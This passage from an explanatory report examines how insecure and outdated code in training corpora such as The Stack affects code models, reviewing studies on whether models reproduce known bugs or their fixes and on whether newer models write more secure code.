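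Lozhkov and colleagues treated two files as near-duplicates if their Jaccard similarity was about 0.7 or more. Jaccard similarity here is the number of five-word sequences that appear in both files, divided by the number that appear in either. Adding the patch `if (len > sizeof buf) return;` to a 500-word file adds five words. If no sequence repeats, the two versions share 492 of 505 sequences, a similarity of 0.97. The deduplication program would therefore group them and discard one.

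The team kept the file from the repository with more stars and forks, and used the latest commit date to break ties. This probably favours the fixed version in many cases, because an original project is often better known than the projects that copied from it. But a famous program with an old copy of a small library could have more stars and forks than the library, and then the old copy would be kept.

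The newest version of the dataset, released in 2026, gives no preference to recent files. According to *The Stack v3*, Hugging Face chose which near-duplicate to keep by stars, then forks, then permissive licence, and finally repository age, favouring the oldest. Hugging Face also published the full collection with all near-duplicates labelled, so other developers could write a rule that prefers patched files.

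Deleting near-duplicate files removes few pasted functions or Stack Overflow snippets. The chat server, the photo viewer and the printer driver may each have `read_name` in otherwise completely different files. All three files would stay in the corpus along with upstream's fixed one, so three of the four examples of the function would be flawed.

### Matching The Stack v2 to later fixes

Jahanshahi and Mockus used file hashes to measure how much of The Stack v2 was out of date. The dataset lists a hash for every file, and World of Code records a file's old and new hashes whenever a commit changes it. They could therefore find commits in any public project that had replaced a file in the dataset with a newer version. They then searched the commit messages for words such as "fix", "bug" and "error", and for CVE identifiers.

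Finding unpatched copies requires searching across projects. The photo viewer's maintainers may never have changed their copy, in which case its history contains no fix. But the upstream project once had an identical file and replaced it, which is enough to identify the photo viewer's file as outdated.

| | Full set | Reduced set |
|---|---|---|
| Different files | 582.9 million | 87.2 million |
| Share with a newer version | 17.3% | 10.2% |
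| Share of those that a bug fix had changed | 17.3% | 14.4% |
| Share of the bug-fixed files whose fix named a CVE | 2.4% | 1.9% |

These percentages come from random samples of files and commits. Multiplying them gives the share of all files with a later bug fix, which is about 3% for the full set and 1.5% for the reduced set (roughly 1.3 million files). Removing duplicates may explain only part of this difference, because the sets also differ in other ways. The reduced set concentrates on 17 programming languages, and the researchers found only a 26% overlap between the two sets, although the full set should have contained all of the reduced one.

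The researchers also searched the whole reduced set for files with a later fix that named a CVE, and found 19,944. The fixes came from 11,907 commits that mentioned 6,947 different CVEs. Scaling up the sample percentages gives about 24,000 files, which is reasonably close.

The median date of the commits that updated files was June 2020, more than three years before the snapshot that Lozhkov and colleagues used, so the dataset's makers could have replaced many of the old files by checking for newer versions.

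### Is one file in 4,400 a lot?

The 19,944 files make up about 0.02% of the reduced set. That is a very small share if the concern is that they could make a model careless in general, because the model would see thousands of other files for each one.

The overall percentage matters less when a model writes a particular function. What it learns about `read_name` depends mostly on the versions of `read_name` in the corpus. If the only version is flawed, 100% of the model's examples of that function are flawed, regardless of the corpus's size. Jahanshahi and Mockus did not report how often the corpus also contained the fixed file, so their count can't show how often only the flawed version is present.

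The count is also a poor estimate of all the insecure code in the dataset. Many developers fix a vulnerability without mentioning its CVE, and an altered copy has a different hash, so the method may not link it to the fix. The method can't detect a flaw that nobody has fixed, and about 58% of the files in the full set had never changed. The researchers suspect that many of these files were hardly used, but some may have needed no changes.

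Some errors make the count too high. A commit that names a CVE can change several files, including some that never had the flaw. The researchers checked 20 of the commits that their keywords had identified as bug fixes, and three were not clearly fixes. They did not test whether a model trained on these files writes the same flaws.

Static analysers flag a much larger share of training code. In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) ran the analyser Bandit on 113,811 Python functions from CodeSearchNet, another public dataset, and it flagged about 6%. They did not check these reports by hand, so some are false alarms. Still, the gap between 6% and 0.02% suggests that most insecure training code contains common mistakes, such as weak encryption and hard-coded passwords, which have no CVE or upstream patch.

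### Filtering training code for security

Most published filters target messy or useless code. Lozhkov and colleagues removed files with very long lines, automatically generated code and large blocks of encoded data. They also removed 59,442 files, or 0.009%, after a malware scan. Malware is harmful on purpose, so this scan is unlikely to catch a length check that a programmer left out by mistake. They list no check for vulnerabilities, and neither does Hugging Face for The Stack v3.

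The ByteDance team trained a model to score each file for readability, modularity, clarity and reusability, and discarded about the lowest-scoring 10%. The insecure file server from the 2010 Gist could easily pass such a filter, since it was short, readable and useful enough for hundreds of people to copy.

At least one developer has filtered its training data for security. *aiXcoder-7B* (2024) describes deleting files in which SonarQube, a static analyser, found problems such as defects and vulnerabilities. SonarQube's maker, Sonar, now sells SonarSweep, a service that repairs and filters training code. Sonar's *Improve data quality for coding LLMs* advertises up to 67% fewer security vulnerabilities in code written by the resulting models, which is the vendor's best case rather than a typical result.

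Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) ran a larger public test in *Quality In, Quality Out*. They further trained a small version of DeepSeek-Coder, an existing code model, on 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack. Semgrep had flagged 4.98% of these functions for problems with security, maintainability or other aspects of quality. The researchers then trained a second copy of the model without the flagged functions or those with syntax errors, and had both models write the same 551,000 functions. Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the first model's output and 2.16% of the second's, and the two models' code was about equally correct.

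This is good evidence that filtering changes what a model writes, but the benefit for security may be smaller than the percentages suggest. They include problems unrelated to security, and the researchers used Semgrep both to filter the data and to judge the results. A flaw that Semgrep can't detect would have stayed in the training data and gone unnoticed in the output. In the DeepSeek test described earlier, Semgrep missed most of the attackable applications.

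Xia and Alalfi also compared models trained with and without the flagged functions, but they learned much less from this and call the evidence weak. They used only five requests, and most of the answers did not work. In the clearest case, the model trained on all the data wrote a database query open to SQL injection, while the other used a safer form.

Jahanshahi and Mockus suggest replacing outdated files with newer versions, which would remove known flaws without making the corpus smaller. Replacement would also work for vulnerabilities that no analyser recognises. But it wouldn't remove flaws that every version contains, and a new version can introduce new bugs. Corpus makers would also have to repeat the process as people discover more flaws.

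### AI-written code in new training sets

Newer corpora also contain code that earlier models wrote. Hugging Face finished collecting The Stack v3 on 7 August 2025, when GitHub already held a substantial amount of AI-written code, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Later collections will probably contain more. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) analysed 302,600 commits attributed to five AI coding assistants in 6,299 public repositories and found a sharp increase from mid-2025.

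*AI Code in the Wild* (2025) examined the top 1,000 GitHub repositories and more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs. It found nearly identical insecure templates in unrelated projects, apparently because the developers had used the same models. Most of the AI-written code was in tests, documentation and routine connecting code, while people wrote most of the core logic and security settings. That may have limited the damage, but the study covers projects only up to 2025.

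A flaw could therefore pass from a model into a public repository and then into the next model's training corpus. Model developers also add model-written code deliberately, as the ByteDance team did in large amounts in the later training of Seed-Coder. Testing whether such code runs would not remove a flaw like the one in `read_name`, because that function works correctly with every name of normal length.

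Experiments show that repeatedly training a model on its own output can damage it, but they don't show that its code becomes less secure. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) trained ten generations of a code model, each on the previous one's output. It measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting a piece of text, and found that errors accumulated. The paper suggests that this could lead to subtle bugs or vulnerabilities.

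Real training sets still contain a lot of human-written code, which makes such a decline less likely. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) summarises earlier research in which mixing in enough real data stabilised the process. In that research, rare examples disappeared when models trained only on generated data. This could help or harm security, because a rare mistake might disappear, but so might a safety check that few programmers include.

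### What developers of the leading models don't disclose

The Stack is directly relevant to the models trained on it, including StarCoder2 and some models from Nvidia and JetBrains. The leading commercial models probably also learned from a lot of GitHub code, but their developers may have filtered it very differently. *Seed-Coder* notes that the developers of the most advanced models of early 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, had disclosed very little about their training data. The developers of Code Llama and DeepSeek-Coder released the models' weights but not the training data. In 2026, Hugging Face still described most code models as trained on data that outsiders never see.

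Outsiders don't know which repositories the developers of these models used, whether they included old versions, which near-duplicates they kept, whether or how well they removed vulnerable code, or how much of the training data other models had written. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 114 papers on training data and generated code and concluded that this secrecy prevents researchers from reliably tracing a model's output to its sources.

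## Shown the place of a known bug, does a model write the bug or the fix?

When researchers give a model the code leading up to a known bug, it writes the bug more often than the fix in most tests, and about as often in the rest. Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022), in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, found that Copilot repeated the original vulnerability in 51 of 153 cases and wrote the fix in 39. Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, also checked which versions were in the training corpus. Their models wrote the bug most often when the corpus contained only the bug, but they still wrote it more often than the fix when the corpus seemed to contain neither version. Copying from training data therefore seems to explain only part of the problem.

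### How the test works

The researchers start with a bug that developers have already fixed, so they have both versions of the code. They delete the faulty line and everything after it, ask the model to continue, and compare what it writes with the two versions. For `read_name`, the model would receive this:

```c
void read_name(const char *msg, size_t len) {
    char buf[64];
```

The model has repeated the vulnerability if it continues with `memcpy(buf, msg, len);` and written the fix if it continues with `if (len > sizeof buf) return;`. It might also write `if (len > 64) len = 64;`, which is safe but matches neither version.

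The model isn't told that this code had a bug, so the task differs from repairing faulty code. The test is harder when the fix adds a line, as in `read_name`, because a model that goes straight to the function's next step repeats the vulnerability. When the fix changes an existing line, the model has to write something there whether it repeats the bug or fixes it, so the comparison is fairer.

### Copilot and 153 vulnerabilities

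Asare and colleagues took their cases from Big-Vul, a collection of vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. They started with the most recent vulnerabilities and kept only those whose fix changed a single block of code in one file. They prepared the files in a separate text editor so that Copilot had no access to the answers in advance, and they usually accepted its first suggestion.

The suggestion was identical to the vulnerable code in 35 cases and to the fix in 31. Three graduate students then compared the other 87 suggestions with both versions, without knowing which was which. They judged 16 of these equivalent to the vulnerable code and eight equivalent to the fix.

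| Year of the CVE | Cases | Vulnerable | Fixed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 51 | 16 (31.4%) | 8 (15.7%) | 27 (52.9%) |
| 2018 | 70 | 24 (34.3%) | 18 (25.7%) | 28 (40.0%) |
| 2019 | 32 | 11 (34.4%) | 13 (40.6%) | 8 (25.0%) |
| Total | 153 | 51 (33.3%) | 39 (25.5%) | 63 (41.2%) |

About a third of Copilot's suggestions matched the vulnerable code for vulnerabilities from both 2017 and 2019. The share that matched the fix rose from 15.7% for 2017 to 40.6% for 2019, while fewer suggestions matched neither version. According to the paper's summary, Copilot was more likely to write vulnerable code for older vulnerabilities, but this is true only among suggestions that matched one of the two versions. Of those, 67% were vulnerable for 2017 and 46% for 2019.

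It isn't clear why Copilot did better with newer fixes. Copilot came out in 2021, so the fixes for all three years were probably public when its training data was collected. Developers may have changed the recently fixed files less since the fix, so the versions in the training data still matched the test. The 2019 figures also rest on only 32 cases.

Copilot's results also depended on the type of weakness. When the flaw was missing input validation, every suggestion that matched either version matched the vulnerable one. Copilot did better when the flaw was using a value without checking that it existed. In one such case, a developer had checked that a message contained a device number but had forgotten to check for a second number, and Copilot wrote both checks. But the prompt ended with the word `if`, which indicated that some kind of check came next. In the paper's example of missing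 input validation, the prompt had no such hint, and Copilot wrote the next step without the check.

The researchers conclude that Copilot is not as bad as human developers, since it repeated only a third of their vulnerabilities. This comparison is unfair to the humans because the researchers chose only places where a person had made a mistake, so people had failed in all 153 cases by definition. The researchers also didn't check whether the 63 unmatched suggestions were safe, or whether any suggestions contained a different flaw.

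### GPT and other models on Java bugs

Jesse and colleagues (2023) gave a language model a similar test with small Java bugs. According to Al-Kaswan and colleagues, the model was almost twice as likely to write the bug as the fix.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, found that models' output split nearly evenly between the bug and the fix. They used 546 bugs from Defects4J, a widely used collection of real bugs in Java projects, and left out those whose fix only added or deleted code. They compared the first line each of seven models wrote with the buggy line and the fixed line. If it matched neither exactly, a program measured which of the two its text resembled more.

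| Model | Exact fix | Exact bug | Closer to fix | Closer to bug | Unlike either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 151 | 152 | 26 | 32 | 185 |
| GPT-3.5 | 125 | 91 | 101 | 87 | 142 |
| GPT-4 | 67 | 59 | 107 | 95 | 218 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 57 | 42 | 76 | 105 | 266 |
| Gemma-7B | 34 | 18 | 88 | 102 | 304 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 31 | 27 | 64 | 88 | 333 |
| CodeGen-350M | 30 | 26 | 97 | 119 | 274 |

The seven models wrote the fix 1,054 times and the bug 1,043 times, counting both exact and close matches. Exact fixes outnumbered exact bugs by 495 to 415. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers and was classed separately, wrote 192 fixes and 178 bugs. Generating several answers and choosing the best didn't help much either. Of the chosen answers that resembled the bug or the fix, about half resembled the bug.

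The "closer" columns are less reliable than the exact matches because they are based on spelling rather than behaviour, and a bug and its fix can differ by a single character. Ten volunteers sorted 300 of the lines by hand and agreed with the program on 84% of them.

The paper's summary says 44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones, but the counts in the table give 40%. GPT-4o raises the overall share considerably, because 83% of its bugs were exact copies, compared with 15% of Gemma's.

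GPT-4o had probably memorised many of these lines. Guo and colleagues repeated the test with bugs from October 2021 to September 2023, which were less likely to be in its training corpus. GPT-4o's exact copies of the bug fell from 27.8% of cases to 6.2%, and of the fix from 27.7% to 11.2%. Gemma's exact copies of the bug rose slightly, from 3.3% to 5.9%, so the newer lines were not simply harder to match. The balance between bug and fix in GPT-4o's output hardly changed, with about 30% of its lines on the newer bugs matching or resembling the bug and 29% the fix.

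Defects4J is especially vulnerable to this problem. Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, found that 80% of its projects were in The Stack. An older model, codegen-multi, correctly predicted 82% of short sequences in Defects4J's files, 34 percentage points more than in new projects. Llama 3.1, which was trained on far more text, showed much less sign of memorisation.

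Ramos and colleagues used only the fixed versions of the files. In one case, codegen-multi reproduced part of a fixed file word for word, including the comments. A model that memorises its training data can therefore write either the bug or the fix from memory, depending on which version it learned.

### Checking which version the models had seen

To find out how much this matters, Al-Kaswan and colleagues chose models whose training corpus they could search. They used three sizes of StarCoder2, SmolLM3 from Hugging Face, and Mellum from JetBrains, all trained on The Stack v2. Mellum was also trained on some undisclosed data. Few good code models allow such a search. Of the 50 best on one leaderboard, only two had public training data, both versions of StarCoder2.

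The researchers used 16,899 pairs of bugs and fixes from ManySStuBs4J, a collection of mistakes in single Java statements, such as a wrong variable name or number. Few of these bugs are likely to be vulnerabilities.

The Stack v2 takes up 68 terabytes, so they searched it with a 90-gigabyte index called a Data Portrait. This is a Bloom filter, like the one in ReDeBug. Its makers divided each file into sequences of 50 characters, ignoring spaces and line breaks, and recorded every sequence in the filter. Any passage of 99 characters copied from the corpus must contain at least one complete sequence, because

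50 + 50 − 1 = 99.

If a statement was shorter than 99 characters, the researchers added code from before and after it until the passage was long enough. They then looked up the buggy and fixed versions separately:

| In the training corpus | Pairs | Share | Average number of commits before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither version | 11,286 | 67% | 4,735 |
| Both versions | 2,169 | 13% | 9,328 |
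| Only the bug | 1,109 | 7% | 14,152 |
| Only the fix | 2,335 | 14% | 6,373 |

When the corpus contained only one of the two versions, it was the fix about twice as often as the bug, which is better than one might expect from the counts of unpatched copies. The bugs that appeared without their fix had survived for an average of 14,152 commits, compared with 6,169 overall, which gave them more time to enter other projects and training sets.

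Some pairs are probably in the wrong group. The filter should give a false match only about once in a thousand lookups, but a 50-character match may cover only code that the two versions share. The researchers would then have counted both versions as seen when the corpus contained only one. The two smaller StarCoder2 models were also trained on only part of The Stack v2, so their training data may not include every passage in the index.

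### What the models wrote

The researchers gave each model up to 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text) from the code before the bug and had it write five continuations. They counted a continuation as the bug or the fix only if it matched that code exactly.

In every group, the models were much more likely to write the bug and never the fix than the other way round. They wrote only the bug most often when the corpus contained just the bug, and least often when it contained neither version. Having only the fix in the corpus led StarCoder2 to write slightly more fixes and made little or no difference to SmolLM3.

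StarCoder2 wrote the bug about as often when the corpus contained both versions as when it contained only the buggy one. This suggests that adding the fixed file to a corpus may not help much if the old one stays in. Replacing outdated files, as Jahanshahi and Mockus propose, would avoid that problem. The evidence is tentative, though, because the group with both versions is the most likely to contain misclassified pairs.

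The three sizes of StarCoder2, from 3 to 15 billion weights, avoided old bugs about equally often.

These differences may overstate the effect of exposure, because the groups contained different kinds of bugs. Those in the "only the bug" group had gone uncorrected for an unusually long time. A mistake that people overlook for so long probably looks natural, and a model might write it for that reason even if it had never seen that code.

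### Why some probability scores favour the fix

Al-Kaswan and colleagues also measured which version each model considered more likely. There are several ways to combine a model's token probabilities into a score for a whole statement. The table shows how often four of these scores favoured the fix for the middle-sized StarCoder2 model:

| Score | Only fix seen | Only bug seen | Both seen | Neither seen |
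|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest probability of any token | 68% | 78% | 73% | 76% |
| Largest probability of any token | 58% | 70% | 65% | 63% |
| Geometric mean | 62% | 44% | 51% | 57% |
| Arithmetic mean | 60% | 38% | 49% | 54% |

The two averages tended to favour whichever version the model had seen, but the smallest and largest probabilities favoured the fix in every group. The researchers take this to mean that the model in some sense "knows" the fix is better but still often writes the bug.

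That conclusion is doubtful, because the smallest probability is a poor guide to what a model will write. The chance of writing a whole statement is the product of all its token probabilities. Here is an invented example with three tokens in each version:

| Version | Token probabilities | Smallest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.096 |
| Fix | 0.8, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.072 |

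Scoring by the smallest token probability favours the fix, even though the model would write the bug more often. This happens because the score ignores two of the three tokens, not because the model has hidden knowledge of the fix.

The smallest-probability score may also cover only some of the pairs. A bug and its fix often begin with the same tokens, as in the example, and if the least likely token is one of these, the two versions tie. Ties seem to have been common for wrong numbers. Among those pairs where Mellum had seen only the bug, this score separated the two versions in 21, while the geometric mean separated them in 158.

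The pattern across the groups is another reason for doubt. The score favoured the fix less when the model had seen only the fix (68%) than when it had seen only the bug (78%). If the score measured what a model had learned about the fix, it should have favoured the fix most strongly in the group that had seen only the fix.

The geometric mean is more informative, but it was higher for the fix in 57% of the pairs where the model had seen neither version, even though the models wrote the bug more often in that group. Length may explain this, because fixes in the collection were longer on average and every extra token is another chance to differ from the expected text. Suppose a bug has four tokens with a probability of 0.6 each, and its fix has six tokens with a probability of 0.65 each. The fix has the higher geometric mean, but the model would write it in full only 7.5% of the time, compared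 with 13% for the bug.

### Flawed examples in the prompt

An assistant can also encounter a vulnerability while working, for example in a project that contains an unpatched copy. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested in *SoK* whether models repeat such a flaw in new code. They showed six models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, either the vulnerable or the patched version of 200 functions from Big-Vul. They then asked for a new function in the same style that solved a different problem. A language model judged whether the new function had the same type of weakness as the original vulnerability.

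| Model | Flawed after a patched example | Flawed after a vulnerable example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.5% | 46.5% |
| o3 | 40.5% | 45.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.5% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3 | 45.5% | 48.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 47.5% | 50.5% |
| Average | 45.4% | 48.7% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The results were similar when the researchers varied the request, even when they told the models to follow the example's patterns exactly. They conclude that modern models resist picking up vulnerabilities from a single example.

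There may be a small effect, but clearly not a large one. All six models wrote flawed code slightly more often after a vulnerable example, and a test with 200 functions in each group could easily miss a difference of several percentage points. Errors by the judging model could also have hidden a difference. In another of the paper's experiments, the same six models were poor at telling vulnerable functions from safe ones, scoring 0.61 to 0.66, where 1 is perfect. Because of such errors, it would also be a mistake to conclude that nearly half of the new functions were really vulnerable.

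This result is compatible with the evidence that exposure in training matters. Wu and colleagues put one example in the prompt and asked for something different, whereas Al-Kaswan and colleagues asked models to continue passages the models might have seen in training. A model could repeat a flawed passage from memory without writing the same flaw into unrelated code.

### Why the tests don't give an overall error rate

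The tests in which a model continues old code can't measure how often it writes bugs in ordinary work, because they use only places where a person made a mistake. Those places are probably harder than average, and many of the bugs had already got past testing and review. The tests also leave out places where a person wrote correct code and the model would have made a mistake.

Guo and colleagues compared places where bugs had occurred with similar lines of ordinary code, mostly from the same files. GPT-4 wrote exactly the correct line in 12% of the places where bugs had occurred and in 30% of the ordinary cases. This supports the idea that the places with past bugs are difficult.

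Comparing answers only with the buggy and fixed versions also leaves many unclassified. In the Copilot test, 41% of suggestions matched neither version, and for the seven models on Defects4J, between 26% and 61% of lines resembled neither. Some of these answers may have avoided the bug in another way, and others may have introduced a new one. Running the code could help distinguish them, but the researchers only compared text.

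The models also had less information than a developer's assistant usually has. They saw only the code before the bug in the same file, and the correct line may depend on code further down or in another file. An assistant that can read the whole project and run its tests might notice that it had used the wrong variable, but it would be less likely to notice the missing length check in `read_name`. Results for ordinary bugs may therefore poorly predict vulnerabilities in code from newer assistants.

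The models in the exposure test were small, with at most 15 billion weights, and some had not been trained to follow instructions.

### Memorised bug or common habit?

As with the insecure file server, a model that repeats a bug may have memorised the code or may be making a common mistake. In one Defects4J bug, a line used an object called `p1` where it should have used `p2`, and GPT-3.5 also wrote `p1`. The faulty line had been public for years, so the model may have memorised it. But the two names are easy to mix up, so it could also have made the mistake without having seen the original.

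Bugs that consist of a wrong number provide some of the best evidence for memory, since the surrounding code often gives no clue to the right value. Mellum's geometric mean favoured the fix in 87 of 118 of these bug-fix pairs when it had seen only the fix, and the bug in 102 of 158 when it had seen only the bug.

There is also evidence for habit. The models wrote bugs more often than fixes even when the index contained neither version, so they can't have memorised most of those passages word for word. For one kind of mistake, a wrong or missing symbol such as the "not" sign, all the models tended to favour the bug even when they had seen only the fix. Mellum's smallest-probability score favoured the bug in 18 of 23 pairs, but the sample is small and the measure is imperfect.

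Asare and colleagues doubted that memorization fully explained Copilot's results, because GitHub had reported that only about 1% of its suggestions copied long passages from the training data. But that figure describes everyday use, when people mostly write new code. The researchers gave Copilot the beginnings of real public files, which makes copying much more likely, so the 1% figure doesn't rule out memorization as the full explanation.

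## Do newer models repeat known insecure patterns less often, and why?

Newer models repeat many well-known insecure patterns less often than older ones, but they still write a lot of working code that an attacker can exploit. GitHub Copilot's share of vulnerable suggestions fell from 37% to 27% between two tests on the same Python tasks. In a 2026 comparison of seven model families, the newest main model in every family wrote secure, working code more often than the first one tested. The improvement is greatest where the fix is to replace an unsafe function with a safe one, and much smaller where the code needs a check that nobody requested.

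A new model version is the closest equivalent to an upstream patch, because it changes what an assistant writes from then on. Unlike a patch, which changes a few chosen lines, a new version can change the answer to any request, so it may remove one flaw and bring back another that the previous version had avoided.

### Copilot on the same tasks, before and after

Pearce and colleagues (2022) wrote short, unfinished programs that a careless programmer could easily complete in an insecure way, and had an early version of Copilot finish them. About 40% of the completed programs were vulnerable. In *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*, Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with 29 of the Python programs and a newer version of Copilot. They checked most of its suggestions with the static analyser CodeQL and the rest by hand.

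Vulnerable suggestions fell from 209 of 572 to 112 of 411. Adding up the scenarios for each weakness shows large improvements in some and clear declines in others:

| Weakness | Original test | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly protected passwords | 40 of 61 (66%) | 3 of 46 (7%) |
| Path traversal | 12 of 30 (40%) | 3 of 25 (12%) |
| Exposed private data | 20 of 57 (35%) | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| Passwords written into the code | 13 of 66 (20%) | 0 of 47 (0%) |
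| Uploads of dangerous files | 32 of 63 (51%) | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Command injection | 15 of 23 (65%) | 10 of 22 (45%) |
| SQL injection | 33 of 57 (58%) | 23 of 52 (44%) |
| Missing identity check | 16 of 55 (29%) | 21 of 44 (48%) |
| Unsafe loading of outside data | 20 of 68 (29%) | 35 of 57 (61%) |

The overall percentages give more weight to scenarios with many suggestions. If every scenario counts equally, the improvement is larger, with the average falling from 40% to 21%. The first suggestion, which a developer is most likely to accept, was vulnerable in 11 of the 29 scenarios in the original test and in five in the replication.

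The two tests differed in ways that make these changes less certain. Majdinasab and colleagues removed duplicate suggestions more strictly and used a newer version of CodeQL. Some of the original searches for hard-coded passwords and path traversal no longer worked in that version, so part of the improvement on those two flaws may come from the change of version. The paper may also have counted some safe suggestions as vulnerable, because two of its own examples look safe from the flaw in question. One passes a web address to the `ping` program as a separate argument, which normally prevents an attacker from adding a second command. The other, listed under missing identity checks, checks the user's current password before changing an email address.

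Some of the improvement may come from changes to Copilot other than the model. In February 2023 GitHub added a system to Copilot that targets common insecure patterns, including hard-coded passwords, SQL injection and path traversal. The results only partly fit this explanation. Hard-coded passwords disappeared, but in one SQL scenario the share of vulnerable code rose from 48% to 70%, because Copilot kept inserting form entries directly into a database command. Developers who used the same model through a tool without such a system would not get this protection.

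### Seven model families on 119 tasks

Pearce and colleagues did not test whether the suggestions worked. A program that does nothing is also hard to attack, so newer benchmarks run functional tests and attacks on the same code. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) used one of these benchmarks, CWEval, to compare 32 models, including three successive main models from each of seven developers. CWEval is the set of 119 short tasks in five languages that Cannavale and colleagues had also used. Each model answered every task 100 times, without any instruction about security.

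Their main measure is the functionality-security gap:

gap = share of programs that work − share that work and resist the attack.

If 90 of 100 programs work and 70 of those also resist the attack, the gap is 20 percentage points. The table shows how many points the gap has changed since each family's first model. A negative number means the gap narrowed.

| Developer | First and newest main model | Middle version | Newest version |
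|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 Sol | −20.5 | −17.5 |
| DeepSeek | V3, V4 Pro | −1.1 | −9.4 |
| MiniMax | M2.1, M3 | +1.0 | −5.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 | +0.5 | −5.0 |
| Z.ai | GLM 4.5, GLM 5.2 | −1.4 | −4.6 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, Kimi K2.7 Code | +0.5 | −3.7 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −6.5 | −2.7 |

The final change in Google's gap, from about 31 points to 28, is too small to be statistically significant, but its code did become safer. The share of its programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%. Subtracting the gap shows that the share that were both working and secure rose from about 38% to 66%. Among working programs, the insecure share fell from about 44% to 30%. The gap shrank only slightly because a model that solves more tasks also has more chances to solve them insecurely.

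It is hard to compare how quickly the model families improved, because MiniMax's three versions came out within six months and Google's were spread over two years. CWEval is older than most of the models, so some may have been trained on its tasks, which would exaggerate their progress. Such training can't explain the weaknesses that stayed the same or got worse.

Nearly all the models failed on log injection, for example. A program might record messages with this line:

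```python
log.write(f"[{time}] Received: {msg}\n")
```

If an attacker sends a message that contains a line break followed by "[12:00] Administrator logged in", the log gains a false entry. Removing line breaks from `msg` prevents this. The fix is short and requires no knowledge of the rest of the program, yet the models rarely included it. This may be because public code rarely includes it either, but Santos de Moura and colleagues did not examine training data.

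Other flaws returned in the newest models. When a task involved searching a text, older models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that looked for the user's exact words. The newest ones treated the words as a regular expression, a pattern written in a small language for describing text. This made the search more powerful, but it also let an attacker enter a pattern that takes so long to process that the program stalls.

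Upgrading can therefore make a particular project less safe. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's cheaper model, was less secure than its predecessor GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses that models handled worst. Results for single weaknesses are less reliable than the overall results, because some are based on only one or two tasks.

Llama did not improve in the tests by Cannavale and colleagues, but it was apparently not typical of models with public weights, since all five families of such models in the table improved.

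### Weak hashes and SQL built from strings

The habits that models have most clearly dropped are those with a well-known safe replacement. Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, collected 117 Stack Overflow answers and 411 programs by nine open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). They covered 31 tasks, such as storing passwords and querying a database. A script then searched the code for text that indicates a secure or insecure method:

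| Pattern | Stack Overflow | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Weak password hash | 17% | 0% |
| Strong password hash | 17% | 100% |
| SQL built by joining strings | 12% | 0% |
| Access open to any website | 25% | 32% |
| Command run through the system shell | 14% | 42% |
| Application's secret key written into the code | 0% | 50% |

A password hash is a scrambled version of a password, which a site stores instead of the password itself. Weak hashing methods such as MD5 are fast, so an attacker who steals the hashes can quickly test billions of guesses. Popular answers from years ago still recommend these weak methods, but the models all used slower ones designed for passwords.

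The new problem of hard-coded secret keys arises because models write complete programs. A Stack Overflow answer often leaves out the configuration, but a model asked for a program that runs will fill in a placeholder such as "your-secret-key". If the developer forgets to replace it, anyone who guesses it may be able to forge a login.

The human percentages are very rough. Only six of the answers were about password hashing, so 17% is a single answer. The paper also states that Stack Overflow answers gave any website access more often than the models did, but its table shows the reverse. And it compares models with people, not older models with newer ones. Still, none of the nine models joined strings to build SQL, whereas 44% of Copilot's suggestions on such tasks in 2023 were vulnerable to SQL injection.

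Rashidi also gave the models 21 short programs, each with one known vulnerability to fix. A repair counted only if the insecure text was gone and an expected secure pattern was present. By that measure, the models fixed 101 of 131 cases, or 77%. Individual models' rates ranged from 52% to 90%.

| Flaw | Counted as fixed |
|---|---|
| SQL built from strings | 27 of 28 |
| Predictable random numbers | 12 of 12 |
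| MD5 for passwords | 13 of 21 |
| Path traversal | 6 of 13 |
| Redirect to any address | 0 of 3 |

SQL repairs were easy because the safe form simply replaces the unsafe one. For path traversal and redirects, the model has to add a check and decide what to allow. In 16% of all attempts, the model removed the insecure pattern without adding the expected defence. That would include a repair that deleted MD5 and stored passwords in plain text, which is worse than the original. It could also include safe repairs that the script did not recognise. Such missed repairs may explain the low score for MD5, because the same group of models always chose a strong hash when writing new code.

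### Flaws that depend on the rest of the application

Models do much worse when secure code depends on how a whole application works. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a benchmark called SusVibes from 186 features in real Python projects. A human developer had first written each feature insecurely and later fixed it. The researchers removed the feature and asked an AI agent to write it again from a description of what it should do. Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 57% of the tasks but secure, working code for only 11.8%.

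One task was to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a tool for building websites. Claude's version worked, but it returned immediately when an account had no usable password. Django does the same amount of work in every case, because differences in response time can reveal which usernames exist. The function's basic purpose doesn't imply this precaution, so Claude would have needed to think about how an attacker might use the login page.

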